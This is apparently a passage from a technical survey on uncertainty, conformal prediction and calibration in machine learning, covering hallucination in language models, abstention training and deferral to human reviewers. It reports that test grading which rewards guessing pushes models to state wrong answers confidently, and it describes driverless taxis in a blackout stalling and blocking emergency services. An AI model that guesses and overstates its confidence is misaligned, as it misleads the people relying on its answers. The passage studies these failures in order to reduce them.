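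Under label shift, the weights depend instead on how common each label is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that an engineer who doesn't know the new mix of labels can use a separate threshold for each one. If coverage is 90% for every label, it is at least 90% for any mix of them, as long as the cases within each label look the same as before. This requires enough calibration cases for every label. If a label has fewer than nine, its 90% threshold is infinite, so every prediction set must include that label.

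### A bound for gradual change

When conditions drift over time, nobody may know the exact weights, but recent cases are likely to be more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues let engineers choose fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1 in advance, with the new case always given a weight of 1. They prove that, for independent cases,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

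Here α is the permitted error rate, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The proof considers swapping the new case with each calibration case. The scores at or below the threshold always hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, so if each swap left all probabilities unchanged, the new case would be covered with probability at least 1 − α. Each swap that changes the probabilities can reduce coverage by at most the size of the change times the weight of that calibration case.

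Suppose a hospital has one calibration case from each of the last 200 days, and the distance grows by 0.001 for each day back. With equal weights, the loss is at most 0.20, so a 90% target guarantees at least 70% coverage. If each day counts 0.95 times as much as the day after it, the loss is at most 0.038 and the guarantee rises to about 86%, but the effective sample size falls to about 39 cases. If each day counted less than 0.90 times as much as the next, the new case would hold more than 10% of the weight and every interval would be infinite.

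In practice, nobody knows the distances, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying coverage. It also offers little protection right after a sudden change, when all the old cases may be very different from the new one. If nothing has changed, fixed weights don't reduce coverage, which is an advantage over reweighting by q(x)/p(x). In an experiment on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals stayed far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

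### Adjusting the target after each miss

If the true outcomes arrive regularly, the system can correct itself without knowing what has changed. Barber and colleagues describe an approach that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, in which the system changes its error target after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

The long-run target α stays fixed, while α_t is the target used for case t. The term miss_t is 1 if the interval missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the next target by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. The table follows a hospital through six patients.

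| Patient | Error target α_t | Intended coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Missed |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Missed |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Covered |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Covered |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | Missed |
| 6 | −0.025 | Every possible value | Covered |

One miss takes nine successes to offset, which is how the rule aims for a miss rate of 10%. Adding up the updates for T patients gives

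average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The target always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is zero or below, the interval includes every possible value, so it can't miss and the target rises. When it is 1 or above, the interval is empty, so it always misses and the target falls. This limit means that after 1,000 patients with these settings, the miss rate must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any sequence of patients, even if the relation between input and label keeps changing.

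The guarantee still permits bad stretches. After 60 successes in a row, the target would have risen from 0.10 to 0.40. If conditions then suddenly worsened, the intervals could miss nine patients in a row before widening to include everything. A smaller γ makes the target steadier but slower to react. With γ = 0.005, the intervals could miss 23 patients in a row even from the starting target of 0.10.

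The long-run rate also doesn't show which patients the intervals miss or whether the intervals are useful. All the misses could be children. A system would meet a 90% target exactly if it gave infinite intervals to nine patients in ten and empty ones to the rest. The rule also needs outcomes to correct its intervals. A hospital learns a patient's length of stay only at discharge, so the corrections come late, and it may never confirm some diagnoses.

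### The limits of detectors for unfamiliar input

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and withhold the prediction. This can work well, as it did for the unseen server type, but a model's confidence is often a poor guide. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, and most methods gave confident answers. Their DNA test mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences it classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. *Trust Issues* (2020) likewise concludes that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

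Distance-based detectors work only if the network's features change when the input does. In the satellite study, corruption changed the features of encoders pre-trained on pictures of the Earth less than those of the general encoders, although accuracy fell about as much. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using features instead of confidence to detect shift, but such a detector could be less sensitive when the features change less. Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether detecting shift this way would improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a related idea, adjusting the temperature according to an image's distance from familiar ones. This helped considerably on mammograms from new scanners, made little difference on chest X-rays and worsened some results on microscope images.

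Such results are mixed partly because a model can still get unfamiliar inputs right. A new scanner, for example, may change every image without affecting the model's accuracy.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct detections. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.82, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flagged 20% of familiar images would then catch about two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones. If 10 of 1,000 X-rays were unfamiliar, the detector would catch about 7 of them and raise 198 false alarms.

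## Why are language models often sure of wrong answers?

Language models make confident errors even on ordinary questions. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. To withhold them, a system needs some signal that the model is guessing.

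### Four signals of confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the *token probabilities* of an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. If a model always answers "1912" but phrases the answer in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no phrasing gets more than 0.5. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because only the letter of the option counts. But Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that when a model reasons before answering and writes that the answer should be C, the letter C is very likely to come next, however poor the reasoning was.

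*Agreement* is the second signal. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers that have the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. The entropy of this spread is called *semantic entropy*. If eight of ten answers mean 1912 and two mean 1913, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, and if all ten differ, it is 3.3 bits. This works well for detecting arbitrary guesses, such as the three birthdays, but not errors that the model repeats. Meyer and colleagues found that three further answers all agreed with the wrong one in four of one model's nine errors and two of another model's eight.

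The third signal is *stated confidence*, a number the model writes with its answer. In the same test, it ranked answers better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. But when Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with reworded but equivalent prompts, the number moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, that would have changed 4% to 9% of the decisions to answer or abstain. A related signal, *P(True)*, is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

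Engineers can also train a predictor on the network's *internal states*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before each model wrote its first word, they took the highest logit among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among words that begin a reply such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network in earlier layers favoured answering, and parts in later layers counteracted them too weakly.

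A small predictor trained on the outputs of those parts decided correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. So the information was in the networks, but the models did not use it. The predictor might do less well at catching ordinary factual errors, because a question the model gets wrong is not necessarily unanswerable.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

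A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. In this task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text's distribution, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do the task if an engineer counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

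error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the cut-off under the model and under the training distribution.

The proof bounds the probability of errors above and below the cut-off separately. Suppose a share s of the plausible errors lies above the cut-off. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least s. Suppose also that valid statements below the cut-off make up a share v of the training distribution. The model must give everything below the cut-off a total probability of at least v − δ. The valid statements there account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the errors there have a total probability of at least v − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two amounts gives the bound, because the error rate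 when judging is (s + v)/2.

The gap δ is normally small after pretraining. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, but this is a weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level.

Birthdays, for example, are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. A model can't work out the birthday of a person missing from its training text, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. The share of birthday statements in that text that are about people who appear only once estimates how often the next statement would be about somebody new. If that share is 20%, a model that has had only pretraining should give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound also subtracts a term for chance variation,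 (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N statements. This term is 0.12 for a million statements and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the bound is useful only for large collections.

Other errors come from false statements in the training text or from a model that is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

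None of this explains why a model would be sure of a wrong birthday. A model that imitates text should spread its probability over many dates, so that it has low confidence in each and gives different answers when asked repeatedly. The paper reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training. The overconfidence must therefore come at least partly from that later training.

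### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favor methods that make models guess.

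The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with a probability p of being right then earns

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.6 a guess loses 0.6 points on average, and at p = 0.9 it gains 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. This is the cost rule for selective prediction, written as a test score.

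Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses could each be the best under some unstated penalty. They also want the penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others rewarded guessing.

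Some direct evidence supports their argument about incentives. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe earlier experiments in which they trained three models with either a right-or-wrong reward or one that penalised errors. When the scoring also penalised errors, training with the penalty did better for every model on both sets of questions, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This is hardly surprising, since those models had trained for a similar score, but the size of the difference shows how much guessing lowered the score.

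### How overconfident are the models?

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

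The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability for each guess comes from American life tables. When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the models were underconfident: their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

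The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46. Any forecaster whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The average gap of nine points depends on the mix of questions, and subtracting nine points from the confidence in every answer would make it less accurate on the easy ones. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The results may therefore not represent the full tests.

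Those models are now old. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test of factual knowledge by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When it appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to the firm's announcement (2025). A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

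Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calls the share it answers wrongly, instead of abstaining, its "hallucination rate". In one of the firm's rankings, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting, answered 67% of all questions correctly and either abstained or gave a wrong answer on the rest.

A hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 60%. It gives wrong answers to 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of all questions, and 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model that is right on 50% and has a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 2% of questions, and only 4% of its answers are wrong. The first model gets more questions right, but an answer from the second is more likely to be correct. A model can also get a very low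 rate by answering almost nothing. In the same ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because it counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model's confidence in it was low or high.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the second group included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the prompts asked those models to reason step by step too.

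In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) instead varied the reasoning effort of the same models. They asked nine reasoning models for up to 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, each with a 95% interval. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, was only 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its effort. More effort made the intervals somewhat wider but did not consistently improve coverage or accuracy. Choosing a more capable model helped more. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

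The wording of the questions may explain part of this overconfidence. A "95% confidence interval" around a survey result usually reflects only sampling error, which is small in a large survey, and some models may have given intervals of that kind. Split conformal prediction, which rescaled each model's intervals using questions with known answers, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

Two other studies found that reasoning can make models' confidence estimates less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. In other subjects, confidence was often more reliable after solving, and on trivia questions it changed little. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gave small models larger reasoning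 budgets on problems designed to mislead them, and found that their confidence could rise without a matching rise in accuracy.

Differences in design explain part of the conflict. LifeEval compares different models, Hobor and colleagues compare effort settings, and *Beyond Calibration* compares two moments in one attempt. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence before and after reasoning should differ. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the right confidence before reasoning is 0.6. After reasoning, the ideal confidence is close to 1 for the six successful attempts and close to 0 for the four failures.

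The tasks also differ. Reasoning about life expectancy can lead a model to estimate the probability it has to state. Reasoning about a half-remembered statistic adds no new facts, and reasoning about a misleading puzzle can add support for an initial wrong idea. These differences would explain the results, although none of the studies tests this directly. For now, engineers should assume that a longer reasoning budget could raise or lower confidence, and measure the effect on their own task.

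### How right-or-wrong rewards sharpen confidence

Reasoning models get much of their skill from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that this kind of reward gives no information about how confident the model should be.

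Rewarding a model for correct answers also changes its token probabilities. Suppose the evidence in a case leaves a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 40% chance of heart failure. A model that has learned these proportions answers "pneumonia" 60% of the time and "heart failure" 40% of the time, so it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). If it always answered "pneumonia", it would be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.6 towards 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this tendency to put most of the probability on a single answer. Accuracy improves, but the model now gives a token probability near 1 to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, and repeated answers all agree.

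Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training with a right-or-wrong reward makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. The effect on stated confidence is less uniform. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.344 to 0.315, but rose on general questions, from 0.469 to 0.515. Qwen3-8B was already a badly overconfident reasoning model before this training, so much of its overconfidence may have arisen earlier.

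### Rewarding accurate confidence

An obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on confidence as well. A method called RLCR has the model state a confidence c after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best on average by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. It then earns p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first z, a model could earn the highest possible reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0.

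Wang and colleagues compared several such methods, all used to train models on mathematics. Ma and colleagues found that improving accuracy conflicted with improving calibration, so their method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the stated confidence. ReDoubt first trains the model to answer and then trains only its confidence. The table also includes CalibSFT, an extra stage of training that Wang and colleagues propose.

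| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
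| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

Every method in the table that rewards calibration cut the ECE on mathematics by at least half without reducing accuracy on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also tested two other methods, CoCA and C3RL, which reduced it only to 0.200 and 0.281. After training, every method had a larger ECE on general questions, which the training did not include.

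One reason is that the confidence values models state stay bunched together, even after reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. Before such training, each of three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and the values were bunched at the high end even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. If a model states 0.95 in 99 responses out of 100, it rarely states 0.4, and so rarely receives the higher reward that 0.4 would have earned. Wang and colleagues prove that the total push on the model's preferences among confidence values is at most twice the combined probability of the rare values, or 0.02 in this example. After training with RLCR, a method of this kind, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only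 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT addresses this by showing the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. It collects 50 attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a target halfway between the success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 30 attempts succeed, each success gets a target of 0.8 and each failure gets 0.3, so the average target equals the success rate, 0.6. The method then trains on equal numbers of responses for every target value. It uses the failed attempts only to teach confidence, so that the model doesn't learn to copy their reasoning. By itself, this stage reduced the AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612, but it improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods that followed it.

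Finlay and colleagues train a model to give two confidence estimates instead of one. Before reasoning, the model estimates its success rate on the problem, and afterwards it predicts whether its particular answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on a mathematics test by 52.5% compared with the best method that trained a single estimate. More radically, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes reading the confidence from the network as a continuous value, so that a calibration penalty can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to write the right digits.

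### Training a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues tested a reward very close to the one Kalai and colleagues propose for grading. For a threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned 0. Dividing these amounts by 1 − τ gives the values Kalai and colleagues propose, which are 1, −τ/(1 − τ) and 0, so the incentive is the same. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions in four ways and tested it with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

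Even with the threshold stated in the prompt, the untrained model answered 79% of questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 43% of those answers were wrong. The trained versions answered 28% to 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of those answers were wrong. The variations in training gave no consistent gain, and all four versions scored lower on average than a simple filter that used recalibrated P(True) to decide whether to release the original model's answer.

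One difficulty resembles the bunching of confidence values. For each question, training compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If the model answers every time, changing τ shifts all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The size of the penalty can influence training only if the model abstains in some of the group's responses.

Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate selector, a second version of the model trained to judge whether a given answer was right. They left the answering model unchanged. The table gives averages over the two thresholds. The score is the average reward per question, so a system that always abstains scores 0.

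| Questions | Method | Answer rate | Error rate on answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | P(True) filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The higher answer rate on TriviaQA comes almost entirely from the stricter threshold, where the simple filter released only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released about a fifth. At the looser threshold, both answered about two questions in five, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine, even the selector did worse than never answering. It had been trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA.

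The automatic grading was also too strict, because it accepted only answers that matched a reference. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these grades did not change the conclusions about TriviaQA, and the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly below 0.

### What trained confidence measures

The weaker results on new kinds of question raise doubts about what a model learns from confidence training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with that probability (0.04). After training, a confidence read from the network had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics held out from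 training. Part of the gain may come from reading the confidence from the network instead of from the text.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answer probabilities to the largest possible entropy. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its chance of answering correctly is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

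On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were of a new type but closely resembled those in training, whereas the medical test covered specialities separate from those in training.

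To check this explanation, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five of their data sets. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine their confidence followed consistency. The farther a test question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely the model's confidence followed consistency. During training, confidence also began to track consistency before it began to track accuracy.

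The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helps only on similar questions. They also seem to have learned to report how concentrated their own answer probabilities are, which works for any question but can't reveal a consistent mistake. These experiments covered small models that answered without reasoning, so the balance between the two abilities might differ in larger ones. Still, the results fit the repeated errors that Meyer and colleagues found, and they mean that good calibration on familiar subjects is weak evidence of good calibration on a new one.

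Outside evidence can reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently, but access to a search engine does not always make the model more accurate. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search improved only about 40% of the estimates and made two of the four models compared significantly less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong grading a model that finds nothing useful still scores best by guessing.

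## What new failures does acting on uncertainty create?

A system that abstains when it is unsure prevents some errors, but it also sends work to people and affects how they decide. This can cause harm even when the uncertainty estimates are good.

### Overloaded reviewers

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 5% to reviewers, who can handle 600 a day. If the cases are independent, the number deferred will typically differ from 500 by only about 22, so a capacity of 600 is ample. But uncertain cases often have a common cause, such as a new scanner or a power cut. If such a cause raises the share deferred to 30% for a day, 3,000 cases will need review and 2,400 will still be waiting at the end of the day. Even if the share falls back to 5% the next morning, the reviewers will have time for only 100 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog will take 24 days.

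On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

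More than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

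Waymo later told a US senator that it has about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One worker for about every 43 cars is enough only if few cars need help at once. With the same staffing, 1,500 simultaneous requests would leave each worker with about 21.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He said such vehicles generally stop and ask for help when unsure. Stopping to ask for help may be sensible for one car, but some of the stalled taxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Clearing the jam could have meant freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

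Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so they cross unlit traffic lights more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but only for a cause the company now knows about. Waymo also created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

A more general remedy is a threshold that depends on the length of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, extend the cost rule for abstaining to include the delays that each new case causes. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the system should defer when

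(1 − p) × C_error > C_review + C_queue,

where C_queue is the expected increase in future costs from adding one more case to the queue. With the earlier costs of 1,000 for an error and 50 for a review, the threshold stays at 0.95 when the reviewers are idle. If the queue is so long that another case would add 150 in delays, the threshold falls to 0.80.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it can learn this only from cases that people review. If it overestimates the accuracy at some level early on, it may stop deferring those cases and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore propose using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until enough cases have been reviewed. In their test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each deferred question before the next one arrived,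 but it was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower.

Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that the mix of cases stays the same, which is not true in a blackout. Lowering the threshold also makes the model answer more doubtful cases itself, possibly when it is least accurate. A system therefore needs a last fallback that works when no reviewer is free. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

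Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this with a model in which accuracy first improves with practice and then declines with workload. The reviewers it provides for testing such methods are simulated, so the size of the effect in a real hospital remains to be measured.

### People who follow wrong answers

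A reviewer who sees the model's answer may be persuaded by it. In a skin cancer experiment described in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), the model was right on 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% after seeing the model's predictions, which is still less than if they had copied the model every time. Their accuracy rose on every case the model got right and fell on every case it got wrong.

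One possible remedy is to tell people how reliable the model is. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with 272 participants. The participants used a short table of facts to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right on 32 of the 40. Some participants also saw the model's accuracy on similar people. To calculate it, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups.

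| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| The prediction only | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. The overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to doubt. But it raised the odds that participants would follow the model by about 31% compared with the prediction alone.

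The evidence for showing accuracy on similar cases is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement over showing only the prediction was 2.5 percentage points, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. And participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do.

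Showing participants more information also made them more likely to follow some of the model's errors. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that for four of the model's eight errors, its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were low, as they should be. Seeing either figure reduced the odds that participants followed these errors by about 40% to 45%, compared with seeing only the prediction. For the other four errors, both figures were misleadingly high. The odds of following these errors were 1.9 times as high for participants who saw the model's accuracy on similar people as for those who saw only the prediction, and 2.8 times as high for those who saw its confidence. The difference between the accuracy and confidence groups was not statistically significant.

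*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians by the same four researchers and a colleague at a medical centre, describes accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support this, because people were more likely to follow the model on those errors when they were shown this accuracy figure than when they were shown only the prediction.

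Even accurate confidence estimates help only if people can do better than the model on the low-confidence cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study it reviews, cautious wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make their judgments more accurate.

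The wording of a language model's answer may not match its confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models from 2025 or earlier, most of them trained to reason at length before answering. They divided the reasoning into steps and had another language model rate how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1. They estimated the tested model's internal confidence in three ways: from its internal states, from its token probabilities, and from how many of ten new continuations agreed with the step.

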